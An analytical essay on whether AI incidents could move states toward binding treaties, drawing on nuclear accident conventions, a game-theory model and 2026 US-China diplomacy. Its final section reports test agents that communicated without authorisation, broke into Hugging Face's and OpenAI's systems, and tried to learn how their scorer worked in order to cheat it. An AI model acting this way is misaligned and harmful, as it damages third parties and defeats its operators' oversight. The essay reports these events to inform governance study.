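# Which kinds of AI incidents could move states toward binding agreements

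## What does it mean to say that an AI incident could lead to a treaty?

States have few legal obligations to one another over artificial intelligence. Governments have signed declarations and endorsed principles, several have founded institutes to test AI models, and the companies that train the most capable models have made voluntary safety promises. No treaty limits what those companies may build. Many people who work on AI policy expect that to change only after something goes badly wrong. The precedent they usually have in mind is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, after which states negotiated two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months.

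In a February 2026 interview at a summit in India, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the heads of the leading AI companies privately wish they could stop (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). One of them, whom he did not name, had told him that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. The remark is second-hand and cannot be independently checked. Even if accurate, it shows how at least one industry leader talks, not how states behave. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, holds a similar view about military AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI), he says he expects lethal mistakes to recur "until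 a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

These statements make claims of different strength. According to Russell, the executive thought a disaster would be enough to make governments act. NDTV's paraphrase, that only such a disaster could make them act, is a stronger claim. Both concern regulation, which a government can impose on firms in its own territory without other governments' agreement. A treaty requires several governments, some of them rivals, to make binding commitments to each other. The claim most worth examining is the more modest one that an incident of the right kind would make a binding agreement more likely or bring it about sooner.

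*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the usual reasons in the research literature for wanting an international agreement, even though national laws are easier to pass. AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking compliance takes cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. Competition between states could also lead them to neglect safety.

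### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. This includes both a drone that kills the wrong person and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late correction. Loss of control means an AI system takes consequential actions that its operators did not intend and could not promptly stop.

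According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. This was an AI incident on any reading, but whether it was a loss of control under the last definition above depends on what OpenAI had meant the agents to do and how fast its staff could stop them.

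A "warning shot" is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger seem real to officials and the public. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, applies the term broadly, to a disaster with victims (Chernobyl), a scientific finding (the hole in the ozone layer, which researchers discovered in 1985) and a product launch (ChatGPT, in November 2022). Because the term is defined by an event's effect on people, an accident that officials dismiss doesn't count as a warning shot. The claim that warning shots make officials take AI risk seriously is therefore true by definition and predicts nothing. The more useful questions are which incidents become warning shots and which of those end in an agreement.

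Diplomats face the same problem of definition. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents. The investor Stephen Wu then asked whether the text defined an incident, and he listed a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possibilities.

### From a hotline to a treaty

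The agreements states might reach after an incident range from very slight to very demanding. The slightest are unwritten understandings. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. Confidence-building measures are slightly firmer. These are modest arrangements, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The classic example is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

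Soft law, a more demanding outcome, consists of declarations, standards and political commitments that states follow without being legally obliged to. Most international work on AI so far has been soft law, including the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and the declaration from the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

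A binding agreement creates legal obligations. It can be a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, or a resolution of the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which can bind every UN member at once. A resolution is quicker because it needs no ratifications, but any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto it.

A treaty's content matters as well as its legal force, because a binding text can require very little. One of the two conventions of 1986 requires a state to notify others when an accident may send radiation across its borders. The other requires states to cooperate in getting help to a country that asks for it, and neither convention closed a reactor. A limit on the activity itself restricts a state and its companies much more. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made its parties cut back the chemicals that destroy ozone,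 and The Option Space credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of them compared with 1990.

For AI, a duty to notify might mean warning other governments that a model had escaped from its developer's servers, and a duty to assist might mean sharing the means to shut it down. Limits would apply to training. Most proposals set them in compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because compute tends to rise with capability and because officials can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposed threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, others at 10²³ and 10²⁴, and one at 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest and matches the threshold above which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

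Proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Some would let only a joint international laboratory train models beyond a second, higher threshold, and some would forbid training altogether beyond a third. Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors examine any model above a single threshold and let an international network of national AI safety institutes pause its development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would find those risks hard to judge because the tests they would rely on are immature. The British institute itself has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

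A treaty prompted by an AI incident might require only some extra paperwork from AI companies and otherwise let them carry on as before, or it might stop the largest training runs in the world. An incident shocking enough to produce the first kind of treaty may be far from enough to produce the second.

### The links between an event and a ratified text

For an AI incident to lead to a treaty, five things have to happen in turn. The event has to occur, it has to become known, people have to blame it on AI, governments have to see it as a danger they share, and they then have to respond with a text that rivals sign and ratify. The Option Space begins with a hypothetical case that can be used to test these steps, in which a rogue AI system shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week before anyone contains it.

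A blackout caused by AI may never happen, or it may happen on the wrong scale to lead to a treaty. If engineers restored power within hours, few ministers would be alarmed, and if society collapsed and never recovered, nobody would be left to negotiate. Governments could not hide a blackout that lasted a week, but its cause could still be hidden, because the grid operator and the AI developer may hold the only logs and both have reasons to keep them private.

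The next step is causal attribution, the judgement that an AI system, rather than a person or another fault, caused the harm. Possible causes of the blackout would include the model's own behaviour, the operator's decision to deploy it and an adversary's misuse of it. Investigators might need months to determine which was responsible, and a government that already suspected sabotage would be unlikely to wait for their findings.

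The next point at which an incident can fail to lead to a treaty is state attribution, the judgement that a particular state is responsible. In a passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thought it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In a rival-implicating incident, where the blame falls on one of the competing powers, the natural response may be retaliation. A no-fault incident, where the blame falls on no single rival and each power can see its own systems failing in the same way, looks like a more promising start for a negotiation.

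Even a danger that everyone recognises may not lead to a treaty. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three conditions coincide: a problem that nobody can deny, a solution that experts have already worked out, and favourable politics. A week without electricity would create such a problem and might shift the politics, but states would still need a workable draft. The Option Space finds no institution for AI that combines technical expertise with the standing to bring rival states together and write one. The release of ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months, made AI's abilities obvious to officials almost at once. It helped to bring about new safety institutes and changes to the EU's AI Act, but the international agreement it led to, the Bletchley declaration, is not binding.

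A treaty can be unlikely even if each link in the chain will probably hold. Suppose the blackout has happened and each of the four remaining links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones have held. The chance of a treaty is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If each link has a 60 per cent chance, the result is about 13 per cent. These inputs are made up, and real links would differ in strength, but the arithmetic is a reason to distrust any forecast that predicts a treaty from the size of a disaster alone.

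### The position in late 2026

States can negotiate a legally binding treaty on AI without a catastrophe, and have already done so once. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The drafting took two years and involved the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*).

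The convention does not refute much more than that, because it is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Signing signals an intention to join, but only ratification commits a party to the obligations. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, three of them member states of the Council, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states.

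If it entered into force, the convention would not restrain the leading developers much either. It commits its parties to keep the design and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit compute or capability. Parties also have some choice over how they deal with private companies, and their declarations already differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors, the EU will work through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

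No other binding agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Trump announced in November 2026 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) had no information about their content or timing. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

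Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a longer history, are in their fourteenth year. On 21 November 2026 the states in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, but did not commit to binding rules. Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, and pointed out that most countries had supported work towards a treaty.

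In the same month, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that, among much else, calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Neither the Parliament nor Guterres can commit the United States or China, the governments whose positions an incident would have to change.

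Four kinds of incident could lead to a treaty. An AI system could escape its operators' control and damage networks that nobody had authorised it to enter. Attackers could kill large numbers of people with a weapon they could not have made without AI. The added ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person, compared with other available tools, is called uplift. AI could also cause an economic shock, such as a market crash within minutes or job losses that build up over years. Scholefield and colleagues left labour-market harm out of their review because the treaty proposals they discuss do not directly apply to it. Finally, a military AI system could mistake a target or misread a warning and set off fighting that neither side had chosen.

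## Which features separated past disasters that produced treaties from those that did not?

No AI incident has yet led to a treaty on AI, so evidence on how disasters lead to agreements has to come from other technologies. Nuclear power is the most useful of these. It had three famous reactor accidents in 32 years, all after states set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology, but only the Chernobyl accident led to binding agreements.

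### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators made mistakes, and part of a reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area. The reforms that followed were domestic. President Carter's commission of inquiry pushed the national regulator to improve operator training and emergency planning, and the power companies founded an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other governments studied the American reports and some sent observers, but none pressed for a treaty. In 1982 the IAEA began sending safety teams to plants whose governments invited them.

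The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Fallout reached Scandinavia before Moscow had said anything, and later spread to Germany. The IAEA's governors held a special session on 21 May and called for two draft agreements. Experts from 62 states then met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). On 26 September the agency's members adopted both texts, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them immediately, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

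The two conventions also took effect quickly, the notification convention on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, needs five ratifications and had one after more than two years.

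In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear events, which only Chernobyl had received before. Governments responded with a non-binding IAEA action plan. One likely reason is that the two conventions of 1986 had already filled the easiest gaps. Governments that wanted a new binding agreement would have had to negotiate about reactor safety itself.

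### What the conventions of 1986 required

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state that has a nuclear accident to tell the IAEA and any country that the accident may affect "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The state must then send whatever information would help those countries limit the harm. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and the release could matter for another country's safety.

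The state where the accident happens judges both points itself. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus for this reason, according to the IAEA's record of the final meeting. He had first proposed a duty to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. The French expert held that a state could still withhold information to protect its national security. Parties may also opt out of the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and may leave the convention on a year's notice.

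The assistance convention is looser still. A country asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide any, and say so, but it need not send anyone. Governments also agreed to tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. Much of the rest deals with practical matters, such as who directs foreign teams, who pays them and whether local courts can try them.

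Neither convention limits the building or running of reactors or sets a safety standard. Flakus and Johnson, who both worked for the IAEA, class them as instruments of emergency response and preparedness. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which diplomats prepared for the September meeting, states that nuclear power "will continue to be an important source of energy" and leaves each country responsible for the safety of its own plants. About 390 plants were operating at the time. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told reporters there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among its members.

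Most of the governments in Vienna wanted to keep the nuclear industry, and many said that the agreements would help restore public confidence in it. Italy's expert argued that effective international measures were needed to make nuclear energy more acceptable to the public. This suggests that states of both Cold War blocs signed quickly partly because the conventions protected an industry they all valued, an appeal that a treaty closing reactors would have lacked.

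Reactor building did slow down, but for reasons outside the conventions. Just Security (2025) cites statistical work that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build plants after Chernobyl than before it. These figures are second-hand, and such associations cannot separate the effect of the accidents from other pressures, such as rising construction costs. Fukushima's effect on national decisions is easier to trace. Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany later closed all 17 of its reactors, although no treaty required either country to do so. An accident can therefore hold back a technology through domestic politics even when states agree on little or nothing internationally.

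### How much of the text already existed

The drafters negotiated two conventions in only five months, partly because they could build on earlier work. Watanabe traces that work back to 1959, when the IAEA planned how it would help a member after a radiation accident. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, and the agency sent model agreements to its members in 1967. Many countries had also recognized the need for help. In a 1982 questionnaire, 44 of 56 indicated that they might need outside help in a major accident, according to the US government's audit office, GAO (1985).

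This work produced two sets of voluntary guidelines shortly before Chernobyl, and Soviet experts took part in both. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the governors asked on 21 May for agreements that took these guidelines into account.

The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advise states to report a release of radioactive material that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention uses the same test in nearly the same words. Both documents call for notice "forthwith" and for contact points available day and night. The guidelines list seven kinds of information to send in an emergency, from the weather to the protective measures taken outside the plant. Article 5 of the convention includes all seven and adds the known or assumed cause of the accident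 and a forecast of how the release will behave.

The convention changed the guidelines' legal force much more than their content, replacing "should" with "shall". The guidelines had advised neighbouring states that might want to make arrangements with each other, whereas the convention created a single duty to notify every country at risk, with the IAEA passing on the news. Under the guidelines, recipients were to keep all the information confidential, but the convention lets them use it as they like unless the sender provides it in confidence.

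The drafters also dropped the most laborious part of the guidelines, a chapter on joint planning. It recommended that neighbouring countries test their emergency plans in exercises, agree on the size of their emergency zones and adopt compatible protective measures. The convention only allows states to consider further arrangements of their own.

The assistance convention also built on earlier guidelines. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) gave the stricken country overall control of foreign teams, while a person chosen by the helpers ran the team from day to day. They also covered costs, legal claims, immunities and customs duties, and stated that they did not themselves oblige anyone to offer help. The convention keeps this division of control and adds a duty to reply to requests for help.

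Most of the substance, then, predated the accident. Chernobyl added the legal obligation, which matters more than it may seem to. Sweden's expert pointed out that the notification convention would create binding duties of a type that no previous multilateral agreement had contained. When a reporter asked Blix what difference the convention would have made in April 1986, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

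The experts struggled most over military accidents. Many of them wanted the duty to notify to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but until the day before the final meeting the American expert had instructions to oppose any explicit or implied mention of these. The compromise was a short extra article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty leaves out. All five nuclear powers then promised to do so voluntarily. The talks turned existing guidance into law in four weeks, but even after the shock of Chernobyl they could not settle a dispute over national security.

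States have also turned nuclear guidance into law without an accident. The IAEA recommended ways to protect nuclear material from theft in 1972, a review conference took up the idea of a convention in 1975, and states adopted one in 1979. It took effect just over seven years later. Watanabe's account mentions no disaster behind it. By comparison, the notification guidelines became a convention within 20 months of their publication, and that convention took effect a month later. This suggests that a disaster can shorten the process by a decade or more, although two conventions with different contents are weak evidence for a specific figure.

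### Five conditions, and how far to trust them

The study of warning shots in The Option Space draws on a wider set of cases, including the ozone hole and COVID-19. It concludes that a warning shot is most likely to lead to an international agreement when its cause is clear, it harms several countries, the main governments' interests align, experts have a solution ready to adopt, and an institution with technical knowledge and diplomatic standing already exists.

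Chernobyl met all five conditions. The study particularly emphasizes the role of the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and which the Soviet Union had already joined. Other bodies would have been less suitable because a veto could have blocked action in the Security Council, the General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise, and the OECD did not include the Soviet Union.

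The IAEA existed in 1979, 1986 and 2011, so its presence cannot explain why the outcomes differed, even if a treaty in 1986 would have been impossible without it. A clear cause cannot explain the difference either, since nobody doubted in any of the three cases that a reactor had failed. Ready solutions explain little more, because model agreements had existed since 1967, twelve years before Three Mile Island, although the fuller guidelines came after it. The clearest differences between 1979 and 1986 are therefore the harm across borders and the politics.

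Three accidents are too few to support much more than this. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so three cases, or even ten, leave most combinations unobserved. The cases are also not independent. The institute that American power companies set up in 1979 became the model for a world association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl, and the conventions that followed Chernobyl changed what was left to negotiate after Fukushima.

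The choice of cases is another weakness. The study picked events that were well documented and that people in AI governance often mention. It usefully includes some that led to no treaty, but disasters that diplomats ignored and everyone else forgot had little chance of being selected. The comparison also leaves out treaties that came before any disaster, including two that the study itself names, on Antarctica and on outer space. The study derived its five conditions from the same cases it uses to illustrate them, so their good fit does not test them. A test would need new cases, scored by people who did not know the outcomes.

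The conditions also overlap "messily", and the study describes its findings as a rough map. For example, harm in several countries gives several governments a reason to act, which helps create the shared interests that count as a separate condition. Political alignment is the most troublesome of the five conditions because governments that agree to a treaty are by definition aligned. It can predict a treaty only if researchers can measure it before negotiations begin.

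In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found similar doubts in them: history does not show what would have happened otherwise, many lessons rest on a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. Hatz still finds such comparisons useful, partly because we can learn from seeing why a nuclear solution would fail for AI. The five conditions are therefore better for identifying obstacles to treaties than for predicting treaties.

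### Six features of an event

Some features that favor a treaty exist before the disaster, and others belong to the disaster itself. Governments can prepare institutions and draft texts years ahead, but they cannot arrange for a disaster to have a clear cause or do harm across borders. Political interests belong to both groups, because governments have them before a disaster and may revise them afterward. An AI incident could have every promising feature of its own and still not lead to a treaty because nobody had written a draft.

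Six features of the event itself seem likely to matter for AI. Scale is the amount of harm, whether in lives, money or disruption. Causal attribution is how soon investigators can trace the harm to an AI system and how many governments accept their finding. Cross-border effects concern how many states suffer and whether these include the powers whose consent a treaty needs. Visibility is how much outsiders can observe without help from the company or state responsible.

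Another feature is that the AI is plainly the cause. This is harder to establish than causal attribution because there must be no attacker, careless operator or broken part that gives the public an easier explanation. Investigators might prove from a suspect's chat records that a model helped him make a weapon, but most people would still blame the suspect. The last feature is that no single rival is to blame, as in a no-fault incident.

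The reactor accidents can be described in the same terms, with the reactor in place of the AI.

| Feature | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Partial meltdown, no immediate deaths | 31 deaths by September 1986, about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Three meltdowns, top international rating |
| Causal attribution | Clear | Clear | Clear |
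| Effects across borders | Negligible | Contamination across much of Europe | Slight |
| Visibility | Heavy press coverage | Radiation alarms in Sweden | Explosions on live television |
| Cause plainly the technology | Yes, along with operators' errors | Yes, along with operators' errors | Partly, after an earthquake and a tsunami |
| Blame that no rival carries | No, an American plant | No, a Soviet plant | Largely, since no Cold War rival was at fault |
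| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two binding conventions | Non-binding action plan |

Scale and borders fit the results fairly well, but not perfectly, since Fukushima was as severe as Chernobyl on the international rating. The row on blame fits badly, because Chernobyl happened in a Soviet plant during the Cold War and still produced agreements that both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. A modest treaty evidently does not require a no-fault incident. Lack of fault may matter more for a demanding treaty, but none of the three accidents produced one.

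AI accidents could differ most from reactor accidents in how hard it is to establish their cause. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the materials for nuclear weapons leave unique traces that inspectors can measure, whereas AI consists largely of software. They are writing about inspecting weapons programmes, but the contrast also applies to accidents. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl more than a thousand kilometres away. A foreign government would have no comparable instrument for detecting that a particular company's model had caused a power cut.

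### Why the death toll is a poor guide

Scale is the most obvious of the six features, but it is easy to overrate. In his classic article *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal about what may come next, so their response depends on what they learn from it as well as on how many it kills. A train crash that kills many people may change little beyond their families and friends, because trains are familiar and the crash reveals nothing new about them. A small accident in a poorly understood technology can cause enormous upheaval if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

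Slovic linked this signal value to two groups of qualities that emerged when researchers asked people to rate many hazards. The first, dread, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. The second covers risks that seem new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear reactors scored high on both. His leading example was the Three Mile Island accident, which killed no one at the plant but cost the nuclear industry and society a great deal.

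If the same reasoning applies to AI, an incident with few victims could alarm the public more than a familiar kind of disaster with thousands, provided it showed a system doing something its makers had believed impossible or under control. Repetition would weaken the effect, because people learn less from the tenth report of an AI agent entering a website without permission than from the first, even if the damage is greater.

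Signal value explains public alarm much better than it explains treaties. Three Mile Island had high signal value and changed the nuclear industry, but the alarm led to American reforms because the United States could correct most of the faults by itself. A treaty requires officials in rival states to revise their view of the danger and conclude that their own country cannot deal with it alone.

### A model of two rival states

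A simple game theory model shows why it matters whose estimates change. The model is the author's illustration, with invented numbers, and it describes a treaty that limits AI development, unlike the conventions of 1986.

Two states each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains A = 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Each state that races adds a probability q of a disaster in which both states lose L = 100 each. Each state's expected payoff is 0 if both hold back and −2qL if both race. If only one races, its expected payoff is A − qL and the other's is −A − qL.

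Each state is therefore better off by 2qL if both hold back than if both race. If the other state keeps its word, a state gains A − qL by racing, which is the temptation to cheat. It gains the same amount by racing if the other state races too. As long as A − qL is positive, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

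When q is 0.02, restraint is worth 4 and the temptation is 8. Suppose an incident persuades both governments that AI is three times as dangerous as they had thought, whoever builds it. This raises q to 0.06, which increases the value of restraint to 12 and reduces the temptation to 4, so an agreement becomes more valuable and easier to keep.

If each state blames only the other's systems, half of this improvement disappears. Suppose each still estimates its own risk at 0.02 but now estimates its rival's at 0.10. Restraint is again worth 12, because the two risks add to 0.12. But the temptation stays at 8, because a state that trusts its own engineers sees no new reason to stop them. Both governments would want a treaty more than before but would be just as tempted to break it.

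The result also changes if the damage stays in the country that causes it. If q is 0.06 and each state bears only the disasters it causes, restraint is worth 6 and the temptation is 4. Each government has the same reason to be careful at home as after the shared shock, but mutual restraint is worth only half as much to it.

If the states face the same choice every year, the value of restraint (V) and the temptation to cheat (T) together determine whether the agreement holds. A state that cheats is assumed to gain T once, after which both states race forever. The agreement then holds if each state values next year's payoff at least T/(T + V) times as much as this year's. The lower this fraction is, the more impatient governments can be and still keep the agreement.

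| Situation | Value of restraint (V) | Temptation (T) | Patience needed, T/(T + V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident, q = 0.02 | 4 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Shared shock, q = 0.06 | 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival's risk revised, own 0.02 and rival's 0.10 | 12 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Harm stays with the racer, q = 0.06 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |

On these numbers, any of the three shocks helps, and the shared one helps most. But the third row assumes that each government thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose instead that both agree on which state has the dangerous systems and put its risk at 0.10. That state's temptation is then zero, so it has nothing to gain from racing. Its rival can then expect to gain 8 by racing alone and has no reason to sign an agreement.

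Great enough danger can make a treaty unnecessary. When q exceeds 0.10, the expected damage from a state's own racing is greater than the 10 it could gain, so each state does better by holding back regardless of what the other does. On these assumptions, a treaty matters most when AI is dangerous enough to worry both governments but not enough to make either hold back without one.

The model has only two states and treats each as a single decision-maker, although companies build most of the systems. Each state knows what the other is doing, so verification is not a problem, and neither can punish the other except by going back to racing. The model also ignores public opinion and the difficulty of negotiating a treaty. The most misleading simplification may be that the value of winning stays fixed, because an incident that reveals how dangerous a system is may also reveal how powerful it is.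 If the shared shock raised A from 10 to 14 and q to 0.06, the temptation to cheat would be 8, the same as before the incident.

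## Could AI systems acting outside human control bring states to an agreement?

The most hopeful case in that model is an incident that convinces both governments that their own AI systems are more dangerous than they had thought. The closest real event so far was in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Much of the diplomacy was under way before the attack, so the attack may have contributed less than the order of events suggests.

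### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

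Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. From 13 to 19 July they also broke further into OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

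*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, whom OpenAI did not pay, read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's safeguards, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of both, which the security firm CrowdStrike helped to check.

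Both inquiries traced the attack to cheating. To complete a task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon found a way to produce answers without doing the work, but many wrongly inferred from a published paper that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers. According to Greenblatt, the reason agents most often recorded for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their results.

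Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence with apparently impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their tendency to adopt one another's goals. Any developer in any country that trains agents by rewarding results could face the same problems, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. A government that wants to play down the incident can reply that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards and missed the early signs, and that better management would fix both.

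The episode counts as a loss of control, though the main failure was in detection. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they could end the tests and lock away the model responsible. An AI system that kept running after its operators tried to shut it down would be a much more serious problem, and nothing like that happened in July.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also hacked companies, after staff mistakenly gave them internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Because several developers reported similar failures within weeks, it became harder to treat the OpenAI attack as one firm's mistake, although all three firms are American.

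### What governments did next

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Lim and Kok (2026) reported the next day in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries would continue their talks on AI safety and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. These were the first official talks on AI between the two governments since Trump returned to office. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

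Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council used almost the same words a day later, but put the next exchange "in November 2026" and wrote "AI" instead of "SI", Trump's term, which the White House had claimed the leaders agreed to use.

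*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met, and that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. The line is a confidence-building measure, and neither statement limits what any company may train.

On 29 September Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Deadlines followed on 3 December, when officials met the companies' representatives. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls should "ensure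 models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", much as models did in July. But the accord is voluntary, and no other state is a party to it.

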